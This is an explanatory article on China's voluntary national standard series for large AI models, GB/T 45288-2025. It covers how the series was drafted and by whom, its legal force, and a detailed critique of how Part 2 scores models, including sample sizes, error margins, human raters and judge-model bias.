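# China's national standard series for large AI models, GB/T 45288-2025

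## How China came to write a national standard for large models, 2023–2024

GB/T 45288-2025, *Artificial intelligence — Large-scale model*, is a voluntary Chinese national standard for large AI models, such as those behind Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen chatbots. *GB/T 45288.1-2025* (2025) defines a large model (大模型) as a deep learning model trained on a large amount of data that can handle complex tasks and generalise to some degree. It generally has at least 100 million parameters, which even small language models easily exceed.

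The standard has three parts. Part 1 sets general requirements, Part 2 describes how to test a model, and Part 3 sets out how to grade companies that provide large-model services. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), which jointly issue China's national standards, published Parts 1 and 2 on 28 February 2025.

A company can now announce that its model conforms to the series. The significance of that announcement depends partly on the technical content, but also on what kind of document the series is and who wrote it.

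### When a voluntary standard binds

The GB/T prefix marks the series as a recommended national standard. GB is short for *guobiao*, "national standard", and the T stands for *tuijian*, "recommended". Standards labelled only GB are mandatory. Under China's Standardization Law, revised in 2017, companies must follow mandatory standards, while the state only encourages them to adopt recommended ones.

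SAMR and SAC issued a mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, on the same day as Parts 1 and 2: *Cybersecurity technology — Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (SAC, 2025). China's cyberspace regulator proposed it to support its own Measures on labelling AI content. The standard applies to companies that offer generative AI services and to the platforms that spread the output, and many of its rules can be checked by simple measurement. The text of a label on an image must be at least 5% as tall as the image's shortest side, and a label on a video must stay on screen for at least two seconds. An audio label can be a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". GB 45438 came into force on 1 September 2025, which gave companies six months to prepare. GB/T 45288 took effect on the day of issue because it is voluntary and companies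 needed no time to prepare.

A recommended standard can still gain force, most firmly when a mandatory rule cites it. For example, GB/T 14402 is a voluntary standard for measuring the heat a material gives off when it burns completely. The mandatory standard GB 8624-2012 cites that method, mainly for testing building materials in the non-combustible class, as the National Fire and Rescue Administration's drafting note on GB/T 14402 (2025) explains. A manufacturer that wants its product in that class therefore has to run the test. The labelling standard, GB 45438, does not give GB/T 45288 this kind of force, because the only standard it cites as binding is one on Chinese character encoding.

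Buyers can also make a standard binding by writing it into a tender or contract, which obliges the supplier to conform. Government offices would be the obvious buyers to do this for large models. The cyberspace regulator has published a guide for them, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated as *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*. The guide does not specify how agencies should choose a model, according to a translators' note, so an agency that wants GB/T 45288 in its tender must add it on its own initiative.

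Otherwise, conformity rests on the company's own declaration. The Standardization Law requires companies to make public which standards they follow, and a company is liable under civil law if its product falls short of the technical requirements in a standard it has declared. A public claim of conformity therefore carries legal risk, but the risk is small if the standard contains few requirements that a product could fail.

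### Too many models, too many rankings

SAC's *Artificial intelligence — Large-scale model, Part 2* (2025) states in its introduction that the drafters wrote the series because institutions in China and abroad had developed more than a hundred large models and ranking lists, and users could hardly judge the technical level of the products or the quality of the related services.

Chinese developers had introduced around 200 large language models by 2024, according to government figures in the South China Morning Post's *Baidu and Zhipu AI's large language models top Chinese generative AI rankings*. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models in an English Context*, Jiang, Miao and Li (2024) of the University of Hong Kong's business school wrote that users were often puzzled by how differently the models behaved and badly needed a systematic evaluation from the user's side. The team ranked 14 models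 in Chinese in January 2024 and 16 models in English in February. However careful, these rankings did not obviously help buyers, who now had two more lists to reconcile with the rest.

A national standard, unlike another ranking, might make results from different laboratories comparable without any single laboratory having to test every model. Everyone would test the same kinds of task and compute the scores with the same formulas. A later paper, *A Standardized Framework for Evaluating Language Quality of Chinese Large Language Models*, still describes evaluation practice as fragmented and too centred on benchmarks to allow good comparisons.

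### A task force, and an early assessment

Work on the series began in May 2023, about half a year after the release of ChatGPT. On 7 July, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, the National Artificial Intelligence Standardization Group, which works under SAC's guidance, announced the task force that would draft the standards. *Baidu, Huawei, and Alibaba to Spearhead China's Effort to Draw Up LLM Standards* (Liao, 2023) describes the three companies as leading the work. *Large scale model testing standard set for China* (Wang, 2023) gives a fuller list, with a research body, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center, at the head and six joint leaders under it: Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, the speech-technology company iFlytek, the security company 360, and China Mobile.

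In December 2023, before this group had finished, models from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and 360 passed what Chinese media called a "large model standard compliance assessment". The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), carried out the assessment to encourage the industry and to start a directory of compliant models.

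Four companies passed the assessment, but the published criteria gave little detail. The Decoder's *China releases first four politically approved language models*, relaying a report in the state-run Global Times, reports that the assessment covered the models' generalisation, intelligence and safety across text, speech and visual content. The article does not give a pass mark, the number of test questions or any scores, and it mentions no model that failed, so readers cannot tell how hard the assessment was to pass.

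The word "approved" in that headline is also misleading, because the assessment can't have been what allowed ERNIE Bot onto the market. By The Decoder's own account, ERNIE Bot had already launched in August and gathered about 100 million users. Models get permission to serve the public through a separate registration with the cyberspace regulator, which had registered 401 generative models by June 2025, according to CESI's *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025).

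The four models passed CESI's assessment in December 2023, some fourteen months before SAMR and SAC issued GB/T 45288, so the "standard" they complied with was not the issued one. CESI may have used an early draft or a framework of its own. Part 2 as issued has a different design, which sorts tests by task and medium and covers safety chiefly through one of eight scales on which human raters score a model's answers. The passes are evidence that CESI had a working assessment early on and that the four companies were willing to take it, but not that the models conform to the later standard.

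### From proposal to issue

SAC/TC28, the national technical committee for information technology standards, is formally responsible for the series. The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) sets up each technical committee for one field, as a standing group of experts from companies, institutes and government. The committee steers each standard in its field from the first proposal to the final text.

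A project starts when a committee or a ministry proposes a standard to SAC and argues that it is needed. For the fire test mentioned above, the argument was that the Chinese text was 17 years old and that the international standard it copied had changed twice since. SAC lists each project it approves in a published plan, under a number. For example, it issued the plan for *Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2022) on 30 December 2022 with the number 20221791-T-469. The first four digits are the year, the T again means "recommended", and the last three digits identify the body in charge.

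Participating organisations then write the draft and a note explaining their choices. The draft goes online for public comment, normally for at least 60 days. The drafters revise it and send it to the committee's members for review. If it passes, the committee submits a version for approval, and SAMR and SAC issue the standard under its final number.

Committees as broad as TC28 leave much of this work to subcommittees. For the fire test, the National Fire and Rescue Administration is in charge of the project, but it handed the drafting and technical review to a subcommittee on fire-resistant materials. TC28's subcommittee for AI is SC42, which takes its number from the international AI committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. SC42 supplies the specialists and organises the detailed work, but the foreword of Part 2 lists TC28 as the body that proposed the standard and is in charge of it. CESI runs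 the secretariats of both TC28 and SC42.

TC28's wide remit in AI includes compilers and inference engines, links between AI chips, computing centres and large models for particular industries, according to CESI's overview. A separate committee, TC260, handles cybersecurity. This division of labour partly explains why a series on large models in general contains so little about safety.

Work on GB/T 45288 began in May 2023, and Parts 1 and 2 were issued 21 months later. That is fast for a national standard, but the models that led the rankings when the task force first met were two or three generations old by the time the text appeared.

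### The 2024 guidelines

While the task force was drafting, the government drew up a plan for AI standards as a whole, the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024). The plan is dated 5 June, and the government put it online on 2 July. MIIT issued it jointly with the cyberspace regulator, SAC, and the National Development and Reform Commission (the state's economic planner).

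The guidelines sort AI standards into seven groups: basics (such as terminology), data and hardware, key technologies, products, manufacturing, other industries, and safety and governance. Large models are one of twelve key technologies. The guidelines call for large-model standards on general technical requirements, evaluation metrics and methods, the maturity of service capability, and the evaluation of generated content. The first three match the subjects of Parts 1, 2 and 3 almost word for word. The fourth has no counterpart in the series. The drafters plan two more parts, one on computer vision models and one on multimodal models, which combine text, images and sound.

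The ministries' guidelines look more like official backing for TC28's series, which was already under way, than like its origin. MIIT's science and technology department had released a draft of the guidelines for comment from 17 to 31 January 2024, and it already contained the same entry on large models. By then the task force had been at work for six months.

Between January and June, the ministries added a seventh group to the draft's six, for "new-style industrialization", the Party's term for upgrading manufacturing with digital technology. The draft had listed smart manufacturing as a single item among the industry applications. The new group covers it from research and design to marketing, with separate entries for raw materials, consumer goods and equipment. The ministries also dropped the draft's target that at least 60% of standards projects concern key general technologies and applications.

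The remaining targets for 2026 are more than 50 new national and industry standards (industry standards are those a ministry approves for its own sector), more than 1,000 companies promoting and applying standards, and Chinese participation in at least 20 international standards. These targets measure only volume, so a committee can meet them with standards that companies gladly adopt because they require little.

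### Who wrote the tests

The foreword of Part 2 lists 77 organisations as drafters, with CESI first and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center second. The list includes all six joint leaders of the 2023 task force and most of the established model developers: Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, iFlytek, Ant Group, Tencent, SenseTime, Zhipu and Baichuan. It also includes universities, among them Tsinghua and Beihang, and many large state customers, such as China Southern Power Grid, China Railway Construction, China Telecom and the state broadcaster. Siemens (China) is the only foreign multinational.

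ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, some of China's best-known model developers, did not help write the tests that a customer may now ask them to take. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were both founded in 2023, so they may have been too young to join when the work began, but that can't explain ByteDance's absence.

There are practical reasons to let companies write the tests for their own products, and most technical standards, in China and elsewhere, are written this way. The people who know how a product fails tend to work for the firms that make it. The task force's rules, as Liao reports them, required participants to show professional competence in both the theory and the industrial use of large models, and in 2023 rather few people outside the developers and the leading universities met that requirement. A voluntary standard also has no effect if companies ignore it, and a company that spent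 two years arguing over the text is more likely to apply it. The guidelines openly favour this approach, listing "enterprises the mainstay" among their principles. Their Chinese text ends with a call for trade associations and standards committees to train companies in the key standards and get them to assess themselves against those standards.

The objection is that a developer who helps choose the tasks and the scoring can steer both toward what its model already does well. Three of the four companies that passed CESI's assessment in December 2023 were then joint leaders of the task force, and the fourth, Tencent, is on the final list of drafters. CESI led the drafting, runs the committee's secretariat, and had already begun to assess models, so it too had a stake in a standard that companies would want to be assessed against.

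Rivalry between developers gives some protection against tests that favour one of them. Baidu would hardly have let Alibaba write in a test that only Alibaba's model could pass, and with 77 organisations taking part, many would have noticed a crude attempt at favouritism. But rivalry doesn't protect against tests that are too easy for everyone, since the developers share an interest in those. The only drafters with a clear reason to press for harder tests were the customers, and several of those, including China Mobile and China Telecom, build large models of their own.

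CESI, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud also helped to draft GB/T 45654-2025, a voluntary safety standard for generative AI. That standard became more detailed between draft and final version, for instance on keeping personal information out of training data, so industry drafters do not always weaken a standard. In *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, CSET's translators find it unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter measures when competition is so fierce and new models arrive so quickly.

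## What Parts 1 and 3 ask of models and of the companies that provide them, early 2025

SAMR and SAC issued the series out of order. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Artificial intelligence — Large-scale model, Part 3* (2025), which covers grading providers, appeared and took effect on 24 January 2025, five weeks before Parts 1 and 2 appeared. Its foreword lists all three parts as published, so the drafters probably expected them to come out together. The gap did little harm because Part 3 does not rely on Part 1. It has its own short list of definitions, which does not include "large model", and it does not list Part 1 among the documents needed to apply it.

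### What counts as a large model

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Artificial intelligence — Large-scale model, Part 1* (2025) defines a large model by conditions on its data, tasks and generalisation, and by its "complex computing architecture". The definition gives no numbers for these conditions. A note under it gives a figure of 100 million parameters (the values that a model adjusts during training) as a general rule, not a strict minimum. According to the note, the count depends on the model's function and the kind of data it handles.

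VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, has about 138 million parameters. The basic version of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, has about 110 million, and GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion. Despite its size, VGG-16 would presumably fail the definition because it only sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, but there is a good case for including BERT. The EU's AI Act mentions a billion parameters, ten times the standard's figure, in a recital on which models count as general-purpose.

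The low figure suits the industrial customers among the drafters. A power company, for example, may want the standard to cover a model that spots faults on power lines, which can be quite small. But the low figure also means that readers can infer almost nothing about a model's ability when a company announces that it is "large" under Part 1.

According to the same note, once a model has converged, meaning that further training hardly improves it, the logarithm of its number of parameters, $N$, is proportional to the logarithm of the amount of training data, $D$. That is, $\log N = k \log D$, or $N = D^k$, for some constant $k$ that the note does not give. The wording is not a translation error, since it also appears in Chinese in the Internet Society of China's *General Technical and Application Support Capability Requirements for Government Large Models* (2025), a group standard (one published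 by an association) that borrows the definition.

Taken literally, the formula depends on the unit of measurement. Counting the data in bytes instead of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) multiplies $D$ by a roughly fixed factor. That adds a constant to $\log D$, so the two logarithms are no longer proportional. The drafters probably meant that the two quantities form a straight line when plotted on logarithmic axes. This is close to the 2022 finding by DeepMind researchers that a developer gets the best model from a given amount of computing power by increasing parameters and data at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens for each parameter.

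Developers have since departed from that ratio on purpose, because a small model trained on a great deal of data is cheaper to run. Meta trained both the 8-billion-parameter and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the same $D$ went with two very different values of $N$. The note may still hold, because it refers to "converged" models and Meta reported that both models were still improving at that point. But then it does not apply to some of the models that companies release. The note is harmless as background, and no company could pass or fail it while $k$ is missing.

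### The model as one element of six

Part 1 sets out a reference architecture, which is an agreed plan of a type of system with a name for each element. A buyer and a supplier who both use the plan can at least be sure that they mean the same thing by "platform" or "tools". The scope of Part 1 runs from developing a large model to deploying and applying it, so the plan takes in much more than the model:

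- The resource pool is the computing hardware that training and operation draw on.
- Tools are the software for building, adapting and running models.
- Data resources include the material for training.
- The model is the trained network itself.
- Industry applications put the model to work in a particular sector.
- The service platform and its components make all this available to users.

The requirements for these six elements fill about five pages. Those for tools are the longest, running from page 4 to page 6. Those for the model start on page 6, after those for data, and end no later than page 7. About a page is little room to specify what a good model is, especially in a standard that covers everything from descendants of BERT to chatbots with hundreds of billions of parameters.

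The emphasis on infrastructure also shows in the three other national standards that Part 1 cites as essential to its own clauses. GB/T 42018-2022 specifies the computing resources of AI platforms. GB/T 45401.1-2025 covers the scheduling of work on AI computing devices and their virtualisation, which lets several users share one chip. GB/T 42755-2023 sets out a procedure for labelling training data and is the only one of the three that covers something that shapes the model's behaviour. None of them concerns safety or the quality of a model's answers.

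Part 1 uses "task" to mean a unit of training or inference (running a trained model to get an answer) that a scheduler assigns to the hardware. A typical task in Part 2 is something like classifying a text or writing code. A supplier whose system "supports many tasks" in the Part 1 sense has good scheduling software, but its model may still be poor at the tasks in Part 2.

### "Shall" and "should"

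Chinese standards distinguish strictly between 应 (*ying*, "shall"), which marks a requirement that a product must meet to conform, and 宜 (*yi*, "should"), which marks a recommendation that a supplier can ignore and still conform. Even in a voluntary standard, a company that claims to conform must meet every "shall" that applies to its product.

The Internet Society of China's standard for government models cites Parts 1 and 3 as essential references. Its clauses are not copied from Part 1, but they cover many of the same topics: data, tools, models, platforms and applications. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), another of the industry ministry's institutes, is first on its list of drafters, followed by many companies that also worked on GB/T 45288, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei.

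This standard requires suppliers to encrypt data in transit and to maintain a regularly updated list of banned and sensitive words. It recommends, but does not require, that they avoid storing sensitive data as plain text and have a procedure for checking that the government information they feed to the model is accurate. Suppliers must defend the model against attacks during training, such as an attacker adding harmful examples to the data, but defending it against attacks once citizens are using it is only recommended.

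Many of the firm requirements are also hard to fail. A supplier shall have the ability to deal with hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The standard suggests connecting the model to an external knowledge base, and then confirming the effect by automatic fact-checking, human review, a feedback channel or regular updates to the knowledge base. It sets no maximum error rate. A supplier that connects a knowledge base and opens a feedback channel has arguably complied, even if the model still invents a tenth of its answers. (Elsewhere, the drafters explain "hallucination control" as controlling and manipulating an AI system by technical means, which suggests that nobody checked that clause very closely.)

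Requirements of this type are still useful to a buyer as a checklist of functions, since a ministry with no AI staff could easily forget to ask for audit logs or a way to restore an interrupted training run. They also give the buyer some grounds for complaint when a promised function is missing. But they only establish that the function exists. Part 1 covers every kind of large model in about five pages of requirements, so many of its clauses are probably of this type too. If so, a company with a well-equipped platform could conform to Part 1 with a mediocre model.

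### How Part 3 grades a provider

Part 3 is a type of standard known as a maturity model. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed the best-known one from the late 1980s, to help the US Department of Defense judge software contractors. Assessors examined how a contractor planned, documented and measured its work and placed it on one of five levels, on the theory that orderly contractors deliver more reliably. Because the level described only how a contractor worked, a contractor on the top level could still write a bad program.

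China already had national standards of this kind before large models. CESI lists GB/T 36073-2018, which grades how an organisation manages its data in eight areas from strategy to quality, and GB/T 37988-2019, which does the same for data security from collection to destruction. Part 3 applies the method to three services:

- *Platform.* The provider supplies hardware and software with which customers develop or use large models.
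- *Development and customisation.* The provider builds a model for a customer or adapts an existing one, for example by fine-tuning, which means training it further on data from the customer's field.
- *Inference and operation.* The provider runs a finished model and keeps it available to users.

Different customers need different services. In its outline of a planned guide to choosing large models, CESI advises start-ups and small firms to call a hosted model over the internet, so the service that matters to them is inference and operation. It suggests large firms consider building on a model platform for more control. It advises banks and hospitals, which have stricter rules on data, to run the model on their own premises or choose a cloud service with advanced security.

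Under Part 3, an assessor scores the provider on the indicators for each service, applies a weight to each group of indicators (an "evaluation domain"), combines the results by a formula and converts the total into a maturity level. Another clause covers the capabilities that the levels require. The public English outline of the standard gives these steps but not the number of levels, the weights or the cut-off scores. According to the outline, the platform's indicators take up about four pages, and those of the other two services about two pages each.

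Huawei and Inspur Cloud, listed right after CESI among Part 3's drafters, both sell platforms of this kind. That may be one reason the platform gets so much space, though a platform also has more components to inspect. Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba Cloud helped draft Part 3 too. Any of these companies can assess itself, since Part 3 allows both providers and customers to carry out the assessment.

How the scores are combined into a level matters to customers. In an invented example, the platform counts for 40% of the total and customisation and inference for 30% each, and a provider scores 95 for its platform, 90 for customisation and 55 for inference, all out of 100. The total is 0.4 × 95 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.3 × 55 = 81.5. If a level starts at 80, the provider reaches it despite its weak inference service, unless every service must also score at least 60. The clause on required capabilities may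 set such a minimum. Even with such a minimum, a small firm that only wants to call a hosted model would learn more from the score for inference and operation than from the overall level.

### The same model at several providers

Under a note to the definition in Part 3, a platform does not include the large model. A provider could therefore earn full marks for its platform before putting any models on it.

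The exclusion makes sense, because platforms and models often come from different companies. In February 2025, within weeks of Part 3's issue, Huawei Cloud, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent Cloud began to offer DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download and run. A customer who chose DeepSeek's R1 got essentially the same model from each cloud, but the service around it differed, for example in price, speed and the help available when something broke. A grade for the service can help this customer choose between the clouds, but it doesn't measure how well R1 summarises contracts or how often it gives dangerous advice.

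The other two services are harder to separate from the model. Customisation produces a changed model, and an assessor can hardly examine an inference service without running a model. Part 3 uses the term "large model system" for a model and a platform together, and its definition of a service covers such systems. So a high level for customisation may well be some evidence that the provider knows how to adapt a model properly. But the level applies to the provider, which may serve dozens of models and replace several within a year, so the customer can't assume that the assessor looked at the one it is about to buy.

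CESI treats these questions separately in its own work. In its system for evaluating large models, service maturity is one group of indicators, alongside groups for comprehension and generation, for performance, and for the needs of particular industries. Security has a separate benchmark, which covers legal compliance, privacy and value alignment (whether the model's answers fit the values its overseers want). In CESI's outline for the guide to choosing models, the buyer looks at what the candidate models can do, then at security and compliance, and separately at the maturity of the technology and tools around them, which is the step Part 3 mainly helps with.

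A company can conform to Part 1 and reach a high level under Part 3 without putting any model through the tests in Part 2. A Chinese standard has to list the documents that are essential to applying it, and neither Part 1 nor Part 3 lists Part 2. Part 3 lists only GB/T 42018-2022, the specification for computing resources. Requiring results from the tests in Part 2 would have linked a provider's level under Part 3 to the quality of its models.

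## How Part 2 tests a model

Only Part 2 of the series deals with how good a model's answers are. It lists 46 typical tasks, 30 for understanding and 16 for generation, and sorts them by medium, counting video as a kind of image.

| Medium | Understanding tasks | Generation tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 10 | 7 | Extracting names and dates from a report |
| Image | 5 | 0 | Finding objects in a photograph |
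| Audio | 3 | 0 | Recognising a speaker by voice |
| Text and image | 8 | 4 | Answering questions about a video |
| Text and audio | 1 | 3 | Transcribing speech |
| Image and audio | 1 | 0 | Spotting abnormal events in a video |
| Text, image and audio | 2 | 2 | Making a video with sound from a description |

Part 2 also divides models into seven types and assigns tasks to each. It does not assign speech recognition, speech synthesis or speech translation to any type, so a text-and-audio model can complete all its assigned tests without being tested specifically on how well it transcribes speech.

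### From 12 basic tasks to five enhanced ones

A text model starts with 12 basic tasks. It classifies texts, extracts information, reasons about causes, applies common sense, breaks a job into steps, answers questions and holds a conversation. It also summarises, translates, expands, rewrites and continues texts. Once it passes these, it moves on to five enhanced tasks: understanding long texts, solving mathematical problems, explaining code, writing code and producing structured data in formats such as JSON.

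The tester must build test data with at least 200 test items for each "capability item" of a task. The data must comply with privacy rules, cover varied situations, and combine public data sets with the tester's own. The tester sends the items to the model through its programming interface, or through its app or website if the model has no open interface. The final result is the average of three runs.

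Part 2 does not define "capability item", so two laboratories could both follow this procedure and still run very different tests. Text classification, for example, is one task with five listed skills, including splitting sentences into words and judging whether a text is positive or negative. Each capability item needs at least 200 test items. If each task counts as one capability item, a text model needs at least 3,400 test items for its 17 tasks. If each listed skill counts as one, the model has 57 capability items and needs at least 11,400 test items.

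Part 2 doesn't give a pass mark for the basic tasks either, so one tester could let a model through to the enhanced tasks at 60% while another could require 90%.

### The formulas

For tasks with a right answer, an annex to Part 2 gives formulas that start from four counts. Suppose a model has to pick out the complaints among a bank's messages. True positives ($TP$) are complaints that it flags, and false negatives ($FN$) are complaints that it misses. False positives ($FP$) are other messages that it wrongly flags, and true negatives ($TN$) are other messages that it rightly leaves alone. Then:

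$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN}$$

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{Precision} \times \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision} + \text{Recall}}$$

If 40 of 200 messages are complaints and the model flags 50 messages, 30 of them correctly, then $TP = 30$, $FP = 20$, $FN = 10$ and $TN = 140$. Accuracy is 170/200, or 85%. Precision is 30/50, or 60%, and recall is 30/40, or 75%. F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 + 0.75), or about 67%.

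F1 is much lower than accuracy here because most messages are not complaints, and accuracy includes the ones the model correctly leaves unflagged. A model that never flags anything would still have an accuracy of 80%. A note in the annex warns about this problem, but Part 2 still uses accuracy for recognising unusual behaviour in videos, such as a person falling, even though such behaviour is rare. Part 2 also tests response time and the false alarm rate, but a model that never raises an alarm has no false alarms, so only recall would reveal that it misses every incident.

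For machine translation, Part 2 uses BLEU, a score that compares the model's translation with a reference translation:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{N} \omega_n \log p_n\right)$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the model's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, $\omega_n$ is the weight for sequences of that length, $N$ is the greatest length counted, and $BP$ is a penalty for translations that are too short. Researchers usually take $N = 4$ and equal weights, but the annex doesn't specify either. It also doesn't specify whether to count words or characters in Chinese, which has no spaces between words, although the choice changes a translation's score.

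The last formula is for Rouge-L. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of characters that occurs in both the model's text and the reference in the same order, though not necessarily side by side:

$$R = \frac{\text{LCS length}}{\text{reference length}} \qquad P = \frac{\text{LCS length}}{\text{output length}}$$

$$\text{Rouge-L} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)RP}{R+\beta^2P}$$

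With the default $\beta = 1$, this has the same form as F1. Researchers mostly use Rouge-L for summaries, but Part 2 has human raters score summaries and does not assign Rouge-L to any task.

### What 200 items can resolve

Suppose a model gets 160 of 200 items right, a score of 80%. The items are a sample of all the questions that the tester could have asked, and a different 200 would probably have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error of such a score. With a score $p$ on $n$ items, it is

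$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} \approx 0.028.$$

The 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from about 74.5% to 85.5%.

Repeating the same items three times does not reduce this error, which comes from the choice of questions. It only reduces the error from run-to-run variation in the model's answers. If the model gives the same answers every time, the interval is as wide after three runs as after one. In an example of Miller's, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across items, three runs would narrow the interval by about a quarter, and no number of runs could narrow it by more than about 42%. A tester who treats the answers as 600 separate items would get an interval of 76.8% to 83.2%, which is too narrow.

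*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the simple formula has problems with small test sets and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For a score of 80% on 200 items, the Wilson interval runs from 73.9% to 85.0%, so the choice of method hardly matters. It matters more near the top of the scale, where leading models now score on many easy tasks. If a model gets all 200 items right, the simple formula gives an uncertainty of zero, while the Wilson interval starts at about 98.1%.

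Comparing two models is harder still. If different laboratories test them on different items and both models score around 80%, the scores have to differ by almost 8 percentage points before a buyer can rule out chance at the usual 95% level. If both models answer the same items, the buyer can compare them question by question, which is more precise because both tend to get the same questions wrong. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The smallest detectable gap between two typical models falls from about 11 points to 8 when the tester compares them question by question, and to between 2 and 4 when the tester also averages several answers to each question.

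The three runs are therefore useful, but most of their benefit depends on testing models on the same items, and Part 2 supplies no common test set. It also does not require results to include a margin of error, so a buyer may see scores of 80% and 84% with no indication that the difference could be due to chance.

### Human raters

In Part 2, human raters score the output of most generation tasks. They appear to score generated code as well, although the criteria in the clause on code are whether it runs and gives the right output, which a computer could check directly.

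The raters first give each answer an overall score from 1 to 5. They then score it on the same scale for eight dimensions: relevance, completeness, usefulness, coherence, consistency when the question is repeated, instruction following, truthfulness and harmfulness. The results are weighted averages, but the annex doesn't give the weights.

The scale is easy to misread because an overall 4 means that most of the answer is correct, while a 3 means that most of it is wrong or untrue. A model could average 3.5 out of 5 with half of its answers mostly wrong. The levels also leave gaps. For usefulness, a 3 requires at least 60% of the answer to be useful and a 2 means that at least 80% is useless, so an answer that is 40% useful fits neither level.

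Harmfulness covers bias, violence, discrimination, illegal content and anything that conflicts with China's "core socialist values", twelve values the Communist Party promotes, from prosperity to friendliness. A score of 5 is the safest. Because the same score covers both political deviation and helping users commit fraud, a buyer who cares about only one of these cannot judge it separately from the score.

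The scale rates how reliably the model refuses harmful requests, but none of the 46 tasks requires the test data to include any. A model tested only on summarising news reports, for example, may never receive a harmful request. Averaging also hides rare failures. A model that scores 5 on 198 items and 1 on the other two averages 4.96. The scale is in an informative annex, which gives guidance but sets no requirements. A separate voluntary standard, GB/T 45654-2025, covers safety.

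The main text sets the rules for the rating process. Testers shall write clear criteria, train the raters, and check the results for bias and inconsistency. They should choose raters who know the field, give them suitable tools, retrain them regularly and collect their feedback. Part 2 doesn't set a level of agreement that raters have to reach or a minimum number of raters, so one trained rater may be enough.

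### A large model as judge

Rating thousands of answers by hand is expensive, and Part 2 allows testers to use another large model as the judge. They must choose a model highly relevant to the task, turn the scoring criteria into a good prompt, have humans review the process, and ensure a stable connection to the judge. They may also use several models to cross-check each other. Research since 2025 supports some of these practices better than others.

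How well a judge agrees with people depends heavily on which model is used. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared the verdicts of 21 models with human verdicts using Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect agreement). On items with an objectively correct answer, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.875 and Llama 3.3 70B only 0.283. On a set that records people's preferences between answers, the best judge reached only 0.511. Part 2 mostly needs judges for questions of quality, where the evidence for model judges is weaker. The tests were also all in English. For video, *MEDit-Bench* (2026) found that a model's verdicts matched people's only weakly and that the model tended to prefer whichever video came first.

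Running a biased judge repeatedly gives little protection against its bias. The small model Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge that Norman and colleagues tested, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1 across repeated runs. It also had the strongest preference for one position. It chose the answer in that position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge, so three runs would repeat the same mistakes.

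A scale like Part 2's has a similar problem even when there is only one answer to judge. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, gave judges a five-point scale and varied the order in which the prompt listed the scores. On one set of summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last score listed 31% of the time and the first 12% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if order had no effect. The order of the criteria also affected the scores, which matters for Part 2 because its scale has eight criteria. One remedy that needs no extra runs is to list the scores in a different order in each of Part 2's three runs. Most judges that benefited from shuffling the scores got about two-thirds of the benefit from three orders.

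Cross-checking with several models helps less than it seems to, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent judges a panel of $k$ models is worth as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}},$$

where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. On the main data set, even their unanimous verdicts matched the majority of 100 human annotators only 91% of the time. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found less overlap in a different panel, where ten judges were worth about 3.5. They also found that accurate frontier models shared more of their errors, so choosing better judges does not make them more independent.

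According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judge models overrate models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because they accept wrong answers that they would have given too. Part 2 allows a company to use its largest model to judge its smaller ones, which may inflate their scores.

The compulsory human review is the best safeguard in these rules, but Part 2 doesn't specify how much of the work people must review. A more useful rule would require people to score a sample of the answers and the tester to report how closely the judge's scores matched the human scores.

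### What a method standard can leave open

Part 2 requires testers to update their data regularly but does not require them to check whether the model saw the test items in training. A model that has memorised the answers can score well without having the skill being tested. Public data sets, which Part 2 tells testers to include, are the most likely to have appeared in training data. China Telecom's report on the future of AI evaluation (2026) says that some leading benchmarks have entered the training data of leading models, which has seriously distorted the results. Yang Mingchuan, who led the team behind the report, is also one of Part 2's named drafters.

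An editing mistake in Part 2 also gives two tasks conflicting definitions. A table defines text expansion as adding detail to an existing text, and text continuation as continuing from a title or summary, but the clauses that explain the tasks, 5.2.5 and 5.2.6, swap these definitions. The harm is small because a text model has to take both tests, but two laboratories may report scores for "expansion" that measure different skills.

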